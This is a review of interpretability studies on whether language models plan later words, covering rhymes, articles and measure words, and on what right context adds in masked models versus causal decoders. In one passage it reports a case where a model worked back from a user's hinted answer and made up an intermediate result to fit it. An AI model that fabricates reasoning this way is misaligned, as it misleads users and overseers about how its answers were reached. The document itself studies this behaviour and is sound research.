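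In a second task, some animals leave a group and the model has to continue after "Now, there". If one is left, it must write "is" before it writes "1". Every model had high recall for the commoner forms, "a" and "are". The differences were in the rarer ones:

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the coming noun, where "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B parameters | 0 | very low | very few |
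| 4B | intermediate | just below chance | many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 8B | intermediate, higher than 4B | perfect | many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | above 0.8 | perfect | many in both cases |

The small models could do the subtraction that gives the later word, but they failed to use its result to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the right number of animals. They did this even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

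The attribution graphs contain a path that would fit an article to the word after it. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the model has written the article. They strengthen features that promote the beginning of "accountant", which in turn strengthen features that promote "an". As in Claude, the planning features seem to be the model's ordinary representations of the word, which are also active in other contexts.

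To test the path, the researchers set the planning features to zero in the cases that each model got right. This lowered the probability of the correct article only where that article was "an". They then raised the same features to five times their strength in the cases that each model got wrong, which greatly improved the predictions of "an". The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so those models already have connections from the noun to the article, and they fail partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough beforehand. Cases that call for "a" hardly changed under either intervention, because the model writes "a" by default and needs the noun mainly when the correct article is "an".

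### Ruling out simpler explanations

Setting randomly chosen active features to zero sometimes made predictions worse, but boosting random features didn't make them better. The improvement therefore depends on which features one boosts.

A second possibility is that the feature for "accountant" raises "an" directly, without any intermediate step. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its final hidden state with an output vector for that token. If a feature has direction *d* and its strength changes by $\Delta a$, its direct effect on the score of "an" is, leaving aside normalisation,

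$$\Delta s_{\text{an}} = \Delta a\, \langle d, u_{\text{an}} \rangle$$

where $u_{\text{an}}$ is the output vector for "an". Words that often occur together may have similar vectors, and the direction for "accountant" might happen to point partly towards "an". Together with some mechanism that raises both articles when one is due, this would be enough to pick the right one.

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by repeating the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect. Setting the planning features to zero then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". They also boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is evidence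 against a fixed link from the noun to its article, but it also means that the backward step depends on a context that already needs an article.

One could still object that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". We find the reply only partly convincing, because a model that has worked out that one dog remains could choose "is" from that fact alone, whether or not it is going to write "1". The article task is better evidence that the model fits the earlier word to the later one, since "an" depends on the sound of "accountant", not its meaning.

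The interventions change the representation of the noun itself, so they are better evidence of a plan than a probe would be. However, only one word separates the planning site from the planned word.

The result extends only partly to other languages. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", recall of "la" did not exceed 0.6 at any model size, and the interventions had little effect because the models had few planning features to change. Results were better for Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The correct measure word depends on the noun. When the researchers replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the strongest. Direct effects accounted for about half of this, and the test used only ten sentences.

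### Rhymes in Qwen-3

The researchers then tested the models on couplets. The largest Qwen-3 model they used, with 32 billion parameters, wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each smaller model added a second line. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs such as "craze" and "page", which share only a vowel.

When the larger models wrote couplets that rhymed, their graphs usually showed something closer to improvisation than to the "rabbit" plan. For example, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There is little sign of planning when the model begins the second line. Around the middle of the line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end. Attention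 brings the "-ayed" sound forward, which makes words such as "laid" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the parts of this circuit separately. Strengthening the features for an approaching end made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too early, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features cut the rhyming rate from 100% to below 20%. The researchers also found the five attention heads whose attention to the first line depended most on these features. Redirecting those heads' attention to the start of the text also reduced rhyming, but by less. Experiments like these can detect a role for attention that the graphs don't show.

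The circuit carries a rhyme sound forward, which could still be a plan. To test this, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those of another couplet at seven times their original strength. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting vowel-only rhymes. This is a substantial effect given how often these models rhyme anyway, and it satisfies the first condition.

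The words in between changed as well. In the two larger models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than lines sampled from the model's probabilities without steering. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the line no more than random sampling did.

The researchers then tested whether the new words made the new rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often after both. When the model completed the steered line without steering, it returned to the old rhyme in close to 60% of cases. The words written under steering had therefore done little to make the new rhyme more likely. After the original line, the model returned to the old rhyme almost every time, but this comparison means little because the researchers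 had selected couplets that rhymed.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning, although the larger models moved slightly in the expected direction on several measures. The test might miss some backward planning because a sound such as "-ayed" fits many words with different meanings, and it's hard to write a line that prepares for all of them. A model might prepare well for "rabbit" but have no way to prepare for words ending in "-it" as a group. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a different test. They removed the first line, had the model supply the last word again, and found signs of backward planning in all 23 open models they studied.

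### Steering towards a word in prose

In a few couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models had features for a specific word before they wrote it. One such feature promoted "night" while the model was writing "in the". Hanna and Ameisen collected these features and strengthened them by factors of three to seven while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The fragments gave no other reason to use the word. The researchers then counted how often the output contained the word, how often the text before it was coherent, and how often that text had changed to fit the word.

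Some continuations met all three criteria. In one story, a girl, Mia, sees a cat and starts to follow it; with steering, she sees a cat "in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even in the 14B model only about 10% of the outputs met all three criteria. The result also depended on how strongly the researchers steered. Steering too strongly could make the model write the target word where it did not fit, or write only that word.

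These phrases are short and common, so the feature for "night" may simply raise the probability of stock phrases that end in "night", starting with their first word. Hanna and Ameisen suspect something like this and regard it as a possible early form of planning. It satisfies both conditions, since the feature leads to the later word and "in the" makes that word more likely, but it involves much less than composing a line to fit its ending. The count also depends on human judgement, because the researchers decided by hand whether a context suited its word. They used Claude to help judge coherence, and it agreed with their own ratings in 80% of the cases they checked.

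### Why small models plan so little

Backward planning may be hard to learn. A model needs a representation of the later word and a separate way to use it in each kind of context, because choosing "an" before "accountant" is very different from building a line that ends on "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn these skills one at a time, starting with the common ones, and only after they have exhausted easier ways to lower the loss.

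They add that ordinary training does little to penalize a model for failing to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even if the model wrongly predicted "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own text might encourage planning more, since a wrong article would then stay in the text. This is a conjecture, and a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models was inconclusive. The base versions were slightly better at articles and the tuned versions much better at choosing "is", which suggests that the kind of training data matters too.

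Backward planning and pre-caching require different training signals, though they are easy to confuse. At "is", the "accountant" features help predict the next token, so the error on that token can train them directly, even under the myopic training of Wu and colleagues. The known effects of the "rabbit" features at the line break come several words later, on "like" and "rabbit". These features could come from pre-caching or from circuit sharing, but nobody has traced how Claude learned them.

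### How a later word can influence earlier ones

When the model chose "like", the word "rabbit" did not exist yet, and nothing guaranteed that it would. What existed was a representation of "rabbit" that the model had computed from the first line, and this contributed both to "like" and, later, to "rabbit". The two words match because they share a cause:

$$\text{first line} \;\rightarrow\; \text{representation of "rabbit"} \;\rightarrow\; \text{"like"}, \text{ and later "rabbit"}$$

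Backward planning is therefore the closest that a causal decoder comes to using right context. In a masked model, the token "rabbit" changes the hidden state at "like" through attention. Claude hasn't written "rabbit" when it reaches that position, but its internal representation of the word can change what it writes there, only because it forms that representation first.

If someone replaced the last word with "habit" after Claude had finished the line, its states at "like" and "starving" would keep their traces of "rabbit", whereas a masked model would recompute those states with "habit" in view. If Claude were reading someone else's poem, "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break would only be guesses about what the poet wrote.

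Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case in which a user hinted at the answer to a hard calculation, and the model worked back from that answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. The hinted answer was already in the left context, where every later position could attend to it, whereas in the couplet the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself.

### Two results that need not conflict

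The studies differ in more than the model:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | One couplet in detail, 25 for the injection test | 985 first lines, graphs for up to 100 couplets per model |
| Features the researchers changed | Whole words, such as "rabbit" | Sounds, such as "-ayed" |
| Where they changed them | Line break | End of the first line |
| How often the ending changed as intended | 70% | About 40% in the 8B and 14B models |
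| Evidence on the words in between | The graph for "like" and rewritten lines | Whether the new line makes the new rhyme more likely |
| Outcome for those words | Good fit in selected examples | No clear advantage for the new line |

Size could reasonably explain the contrast, since planning grew with size within Qwen-3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku may be further along that trend. But the table shows other differences that could also explain it. Injecting a whole word gives a model a definite target, while injecting a sound leaves the choice of word open. The features also came from different kinds of dictionary. Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer, and they say their rule for finding sound features missed a fair number of them. Position may also matter. In Claude, steering worked only at the line break, and among the open models tested in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui,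 2026), only Gemma-3-27B relied on that position.

The evidence from Claude also consists of individual examples, which can show that backward planning occurs but not how often. Maar and colleagues object that the examples are few and that outsiders cannot repeat the work on a closed model. The Qwen-3 figures are averages over many couplets, and in such averages a model that planned backward in one couplet out of twenty would look almost the same as one that never did. The two teams are not fully independent, because Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic worked on both studies and both used versions of the same tracing method.

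We think the Claude study provides good evidence that a causal decoder can choose an ending and fit a line to it, and that the Qwen-3 study provides good reason not to expect this from every model that rhymes. Running each study's test on the other model would be more informative than either current result. Researchers could remove the last word from each of Claude's steered lines and measure whether the rest makes "green" more likely than the original line did. In Qwen-3, they could inject features for whole words at the line break and check whether the model starts writing lines that lead up to those words.

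## Where open models keep the coming rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an injected word changed the ending of the second line only when the researchers injected it at the line break. This suggests that the model chooses the rhyme before it writes the line. But a model can also write the line until it needs a rhyme, then attend back to the last word of the first line and match its sound. The Qwen-3 couplets looked more like this. Only choosing the rhyme early counts as preparing for a later word, because looking back is ordinary attention to earlier tokens, which the causal mask allows at every position.

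### What patching can tell apart

Ma and Rui use pairs of first lines that differ in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They patch a single hidden state from a run on the "fear" line into a run on the "fright" line. If the couplet then ends on "appear" instead of "night", the patched state affected the rhyme.

The effect of a patch depends on its layer, because later positions read the change only in the layers above it. Suppose a model copies the sound of "fright" to the line break around layer 30 and then takes the rhyme from there. A patch at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme only if it is made below layer 30, before the copying. A patch at the line break changes the rhyme only if it is made above layer 30, because below that the model has yet to copy the original sound there.

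| How the model gets its rhyme | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| It looks back at the last word | Works up to the layer where the model reads the sound | No effect at any layer |
| It reads a copy at the line break | Works only below the layer of the copying | Works only above that layer |

Patching the last word in all layers at once changes the rhyme in both cases, since any copy at the line break will then have the wrong sound. The experiment locates the information about the rhyme, but it doesn't show when the model chooses a word.

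### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues compared 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering instead of patching. For each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", they had another model write 105 first lines, and they averaged the hidden states of the model under study over 85 of them. The steering vector from family *A* to family *B* is the difference between the two averages, enlarged by half:

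$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_B - \bar h_A\big)$$

They added this vector at one token and one layer, and had the model generate 50 versions of the second line for each of the 20 remaining first lines.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The steered rate was much lower only in two base models, Gemma-3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which also rhymed poorly without steering.

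The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such words lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and had each model fill in the last word again. All 23 models produced words from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers took to be the average frequency of the other nine families.

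For ordinary lines, the model could produce this result without planning. A first line about the night makes a second line about the stars likely, and "bright" may be a likely word in that second line even if the model didn't plan a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the refilled word came from the new family nearly as often as in unsteered couplets, even though the first line still belonged to the old family. The steering vector could still carry some meaning, since it is an average over lines ending in particular words. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing training lines for families in which too many examples ended in the same word.

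However, steering at the last word can't show whether a model commits to a rhyme early or reads the sound back from that word later. The vector makes the state at "wing" more like the state at "night", which would affect the rhyme in either case. Steering at the line break distinguishes the two better, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions.

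### How Gemma 2 9B reads the rhyme

Maar and colleagues traced how the steering reaches the second line in Gemma 2 9B. Their first example opens with a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", and the second line begins "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, the model is more likely to continue with "every trick", but adding a vector towards "-ain" at the line break makes "sun and rain" the more likely continuation.

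They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 with those from the steered run. In four examples, this alone recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. The feed-forward networks above these heads turn the heads' outputs into specific words.

Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but their output makes a real difference only at certain points, usually towards the end. So Gemma 2 9B has information about the rhyme at the line break and retrieves it from there when a choice of words depends on it. This happens early enough to affect more than the last word. "Sun and rain", for example, reaches its rhyme on the third word, so the rhyme has to affect the model's choice of "sun".

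A sparse feature is further evidence for the line break's role in this model. The feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break, which fits the finding that steering at the line break fails in Llama.

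### The whale and its article

Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and built steering vectors from questions that suggest one or the other. When either noun could answer a question, such as which large mammal is endangered, steering near the end of the question shifted the answers towards the chosen noun. In all 23 models, it also shifted the choice between "a" and "an", which comes before the noun, towards the article that matches the chosen noun.

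When the question clearly called for one noun, steering towards the other was much weaker, as would be expected if later positions can recompute the answer from the rest of the question. The vector comes from questions about whales and questions about elephants, so it may also change what the question seems to be about. The model could then answer the altered question in the ordinary way, with no answer stored at the point of steering. As with "an accountant", only the article separates the start of the answer from the noun, so the preparation covers a single word.

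A smaller test on Gemma-3-27B used questions about how many keys are left after some are lost, where the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number. Steering from answers of one to answers of three changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number, so it looks like a direct effect on the verb. Steering in the other direction changed the verb and the number in about 9% of cases each. The best evidence for a plan comes from a single question, where steering produced "is" in 93% of outputs and "1" in 58%. Writing "is" into the prompt instead never produced "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb.

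### A handover at layer 30

Ma and Rui looked for planning at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish two properties that people tend to group together as "planning". A state is *planning-compatible* if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. A position is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its state changes the rhyme.

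The control was ordinary text, where probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme also comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes on the line break's state predicted it far better. They also did better than probes on the words after the line break. Their advantage over probes on the first of those words grew in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this advantage was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

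The control shows that hidden states don't routinely carry the eighth token ahead. It is weaker evidence that the model plans a rhyme, because the last word of a couplet is much easier to predict than the eighth word of ordinary text. A probe that can recognise "fright" can narrow the coming rhyme to a few likely words. Ma and Rui point out that attention may have brought "fright" to the line break without the model using it there.

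Patching shows that this is what happens in nearly all the models. The table gives the share of couplets that switched to the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers patched one position in all layers at once:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
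| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, the coming rhyme could be read from the state at the line break, but replacing that state had almost no effect on the rhyme the models produced. These models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

Gemma-3-27B behaves like the model in the second row of the first table. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, they found that around layer 30 the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose. The line-break effect peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%.

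Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry out most of this handover. Ma and Rui found them by ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, and replacing three together had almost none, but replacing five together changed the rhyme in 46% of couplets.

A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through the heads to the line break. The researchers first ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded what each head sent to the line break. In a second run, they left the prompt unchanged but replaced the five heads' outputs at the line break with the recorded ones. This changed the rhyme in 57% of couplets, compared with 63% when they had replaced the whole state. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing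 those of feed-forward networks at the line break.

All the patching rates come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the exact figure could easily differ on other couplets. The location is better supported, because steering with ten rhyme schemes gave the same handover around layer 30, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break over the next ten layers.

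### A copied sound or a chosen word

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break might not hold a decision about how the next line will end. The heads bring over information from "fright", and the measurements count any line that rhymes with the other prompt's word as a success. Copying only the sound "-ight" to the line break would be enough to produce such a rhyme. The model could then choose between "night", "light" and "sight" only at the end of the line. It would still be looking back for the rhyme, but to the line break instead of to "fright".

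Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma models between two words that rhyme. They built a vector from first lines that nearly always led Gemma to end the second line with "night" and others that led it to end with "light", and applied it at the line break after a first line ending in "tight". It changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. Information about the rhyme sound alone could not favour one of these words over the other, so the line break in the larger model can hold something that favours a particular word. This may be the word itself or a topic, such as darkness or lamps, that makes the word more likely. They used a handful of training lines and reported results for one test prompt.

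Gemma-3-27B can get the rhyme from either the last word of the first line or the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped the second line from attending to only one of these positions, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. The words leading up to the rhyme fitted it best when both positions were available. This may be why patching the line break has less effect than patching the last word, since some of the original sound can still reach the second line directly from that word.

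A cleaner test would patch activations at the line break from one first line to another, using two lines that rhyme with each other but usually lead to different last words. The rhyme sound would be the same in both runs, so a change of ending would have to come from something more specific than the sound. The two lines would need to be as similar in topic as "fright" and "fear" are in Ma and Rui's pairs.

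### A replication at a different token

In the single-author preprint *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first claimed to have replicated Claude's planning site in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin withdrew an important part of that claim in the July 2026 revision. The effective position in these models is the last token of the prompt, and the line break has no causal effect.

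Jacopin gave the model three full lines and most of a fourth, as in "And found a hidden passage", so that the rhyme was the next word. At each token in turn, he suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around". Doing this at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, while doing it at any other token left the probability unchanged. The two results could be confused because a graph of Jacopin's has a single spike, like the one for Claude. But Claude's spike is several words before the rhyme, while Jacopin's is at the token just before it, and changing the next word from the position that predicts it isn't evidence of planning.

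The preprint's term *prolepsis* can mislead in the same way. It means that a model's early layers determine an answer and later layers don't correct it. "Early" here refers to layers, not to position in the text, so this can all happen at the position just before the rhyme. An appendix still compares the share of tests with a spike at the last token, 62% to 85%, with the 70% success rate for Claude, but that 70% measures how often lines ended on an injected word.

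*Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin's follow-up of September 2026, checked the line break properly. It added two small Qwen3 models and let the models compose the whole fourth line. Injecting "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B was strong enough to make it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but the line still ended on the old rhyme.

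The experiment found no evidence that steering redirected the planned rhyme. Among lines without the injected word, 17 had the new rhyme without steering and none had it with steering. Counting all lines, steering raised the number with the new rhyme slightly, from 21 to 38 of 720, but many of those lines contained the injected word. A line that opens with "around" and ends on the same word is not evidence of a redirected plan. Excluding these lines was not part of the experiment's original plan, but the conclusion is the same under all the ways of counting he tried.

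Jacopin found his features by looking for those that promote a given word as output. Such features may not be the ones that carry a plan several words before the rhyme, so he also patched whole hidden states. He used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and replaced the line break's state in Gemma 2 2B with the other poem's at every layer. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could well be chance. The model kept its own poem's rhyme in only about 30% of lines, so even a perfect swap could not have produced the other rhyme much more often than that, but 11 lines are less than 1%. The states at the line break did differ between the two poems, so the model had information about the last word there but did not use it for the rhyme.

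Jacopin favors the explanation that these models choose the rhyme when they have to write it, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. His experiments fit this explanation, but he didn't patch the last word of the previous line. Ma and Rui's results show that even 1-billion-parameter models depend on that word. A small model can keep the rhyme sound at that word's position until the end of the current line, then move it to the position that predicts the rhyme.

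In the July version, Jacopin reports that six methods that work directly on hidden states, including steering and patching, failed to redirect a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and that only sparse features succeeded. He applied steering and patching at the last token of the prompt and required the target word to become the model's top prediction. But Ma and Rui changed rhymes in models of similar size with ordinary patching, by patching at the last word of the previous line instead and accepting any word with the right sound.

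### Agreement on the place, dispute about the plan

| Study | Models | Intervention | Where the line break controlled the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering with average states | Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Patching, with steering as a check | Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Sparse features, patching in one model | None |

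The three studies' findings about the line break are compatible. Among the models that keep the coming rhyme there, Gemma-3-27B is the only one that two teams tested, and both found the rhyme at that position. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so their result doesn't contradict the one for Gemma 2 9B. Jacopin's models are all smaller than these two Gemma models.

Neither size nor tokenisation alone explains which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3 70B don't. Gemma models split a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models don't use the line break despite splitting the tokens. Ma and Rui leave open what sets Gemma-3-27B apart.

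The studies disagree about how common planning is. Maar and colleagues call it universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal word. A model meets this definition if it stores the sound of "fright" at that word and uses it to end the next line with "night", so nearly any model that rhymes plans forward in this sense. If planning instead means choosing the ending before starting the line, steering at the last word is not evidence for it, and most open models show no sign of it at the line break.

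Their claim also rests on the words before the rhyme, where it conflicts with other work. Hanna and Ameisen found that lines written under steering did little to make the new rhyme more likely in Qwen-3, a family in which Maar and colleagues report backward planning at every size. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, where it strongly favours the old rhyme and can hide a weak effect of the new words. Maar and colleagues removed that line, which makes a weak effect visible, and compared the result with chance. Both findings could therefore be right if the words before the rhyme favour it only slightly. Nainani and colleagues give another reason for doubt, since Gemma-2-2B seems to have improvised its answer to the "grab it" line. A slight preference averaged over a thousand couplets is compatible with improvisation in any one of them, so "universal" is too strong a word for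 how the models write a particular line.

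## What later words add to the representation of earlier ones

When a masked model reads a finished text, it can use later words to represent every earlier one. To measure how much this helps, researchers have trained masked models and causal (left-to-right) decoders on the same data, given decoders the same text twice, and removed the causal mask from decoders after training.

### How "steep" reaches "bank"

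In a masked model, the states of all the words change together, layer by layer. In "The bank was steep", the query at "bank" can match the key at "steep" in the first layer. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward network, the new state is

$$h^{(1)}_2 = h^{(0)}_2 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \alpha_{2j}\, v_j$$

In a causal decoder, the same sum stops at *j* = 2, the position of "bank" itself.

One layer is enough for a clear clue such as "steep", but some clues are ambiguous themselves, like "mouth" in "The bank lay near the mouth of the Thames". The first layer can use "Thames" to interpret "mouth" as a river mouth, and the second can use that interpretation to clarify "bank". Information can pass leftwards through several words in this way, with one layer for each step.

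Word meaning also seems to be most accessible at different depths in the two kinds of model. Marques and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 by Liu and colleagues (2024), in which meaning was most accessible around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in masked models the later layers are usually more informative. A likely reason is that the upper layers of a left-to-right model have to predict the next token, while a masked model doesn't have to predict a word it can already see. These measurements don't show how much of a word's meaning came from later words. Comparing models that can and can't attend to later words tests this more directly.

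### Masked and causal models trained on the same data

Devlin and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind when they introduced BERT in 2018. They trained a left-to-right model and a masked model on the same data, and kept the left-to-right restriction when they adapted the first model to each task. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the left-to-right model's accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 83.9% for the masked model. The gap was much larger on SQuAD, where a model marks the words of a passage that answer a question. There the left-to-right model had an F1 score of 77.8, compared with 87.9 for the masked model. Adding a small network that read the left-to-right model's final states in both directions raised its F1 score to 84.9.

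MNLI needs one judgement about two whole sentences, which the model can make at the end, after reading both. SQuAD needs a decision at every word of the passage, and the left-to-right model has to make each one without seeing the words that follow. This difference doesn't explain every result, because the left-to-right model also lost nine points in judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with little training data.

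In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with modern methods. Their Ettin suite pairs a masked model with a causal decoder at several sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same shape and training data, up to 2 trillion tokens.

At 1 billion parameters, the masked model scored 91.8% on MNLI and the causal model scored 89.9%. On finding the passage that answers a search query, they scored 43.35 and 41.70. The masked model's small advantage can outweigh a large difference in model size. On MNLI, the masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, higher than the 88.2% scored by the causal model with 400 million.

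Access to later words may not explain the whole difference, since the models in each pair also had different training tasks. Another result from the same study suggests that the training task itself matters. Weller and colleagues trained the finished 1-billion-parameter masked model further as a causal decoder. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it scored 37.0%, while the model that had been causal from the start scored 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Neither model could attend to later words while answering. The converted model's extra training may account for part of its lead, but some of the advantage of masked training evidently remains without access to later words. On mathematical word problems, the original decoder did better, scoring 32.0% to the converted model's 18.9%.

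### Learning from both sides and reading from both sides

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, let every model attend in both directions during fine-tuning, to study the effect of the pretraining task alone. The causal models were pretrained from left to right and first had access to later words during fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples. The main comparison used models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

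| Task | Which training did better |
|---|---|
| Classifying whole texts | Masked, by a margin that grew with model size |
| Marking the answer to a question | Masked, by the largest margin |
| Finding documents for a query | Masked, by a margin that shrank with model size |
| Labelling single words, such as names | Causal training matched masked training, and was clearly ahead at 610 million parameters |

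The last row is surprising if one expects word labels to depend most on the surrounding words. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name or a word type needs less context from both sides than the other tasks do, though they leave this for further research. Their experiment can't settle it, because every model could attend to later words while labelling. Testing whether labelling needs right context would require a model without access to it. The experiment does show that a causally trained model can learn to use right context for labelling within a short fine-tuning run.

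Models also learned faster at first with causal training, which gives them a prediction to learn from at every position, while masked training gives one only at the hidden tokens. Causally trained models were ahead until about step 10,000 of 42,000 for classification and question answering, until step 20,000 for search, and throughout for word labels. The best results came from combining the two. Models that spent the first quarter of their steps on causal training and the rest on masked training did better than those that had only masked training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar order for masked models that are already trained, with a period of causal training before a final masked phase.

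### Giving the model the text twice

Springer and colleagues give a causal decoder right context by repeating the input, without changing the model's weights or mask. In "The bank was steep. The bank was steep.", the second "bank" can attend to the first "steep". They ask the model to rewrite a sentence, supply the same sentence as the rewritten version, and take hidden states only from the second copy. They call the resulting vectors echo embeddings. The instruction is meant to encourage the model to use the first copy while processing the second.

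Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, work out how much of the attention becomes two-sided. Suppose a text of *n* tokens appears *k* times. The table of attention weights then has *kn* rows and *kn* columns, which divide into $k^2$ square blocks. Each block holds the weights with which one copy attends to another. For two copies the blocks are:

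| | Attending to the first copy | Attending to the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Each word sees itself and earlier words | Nothing |
| Second copy | Each word sees the whole text | Each word sees itself and earlier words |

In general, a copy can attend to all the copies before it in full and to itself in part. The number of blocks that aren't zero is $k(k+1)/2$. Of these, *k* lie on the diagonal, where a copy attends to itself, which leaves $k(k-1)/2$ blocks that link a copy to an earlier complete one. Their share is

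$$\frac{k(k-1)/2}{k(k+1)/2} = \frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

This is one third for two copies, one half for three and four fifths for nine.

The share is calculated over all the copies, although only the last one supplies the vectors. That copy attends to *k* blocks, of which *k* − 1 are complete, so for two copies the relevant share is one half. Neither figure measures information, because every word of the text is already available at every position of the second copy, and a third adds no information.

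A third copy can still help because it has better states to attend to. In the sentence about the Thames, the second "bank" attends to the first "mouth", which the model processed before it reached "Thames". The third "bank" can attend to the second "mouth", which the model processed after "Thames" had appeared once. Because the second "bank" can also attend to "Thames" directly, a third copy should help most where a clue is hard to interpret without the words that follow it. Kukić and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that each further copy gives the model more processing for each word.

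### Labelling words with and without the later text

Kukić and colleagues tested repetition on tasks that require a model to label each word of a sentence: finding names in news text, finding what a restaurant review praises or criticises, picking out details in requests to a bank or hotel, and identifying the words that report an event. The labels distinguish the first word of a phrase from the words that continue it. A causal decoder therefore has to predict whether "Bank" in "Bank of England" begins an organisation's name without access to "of England".

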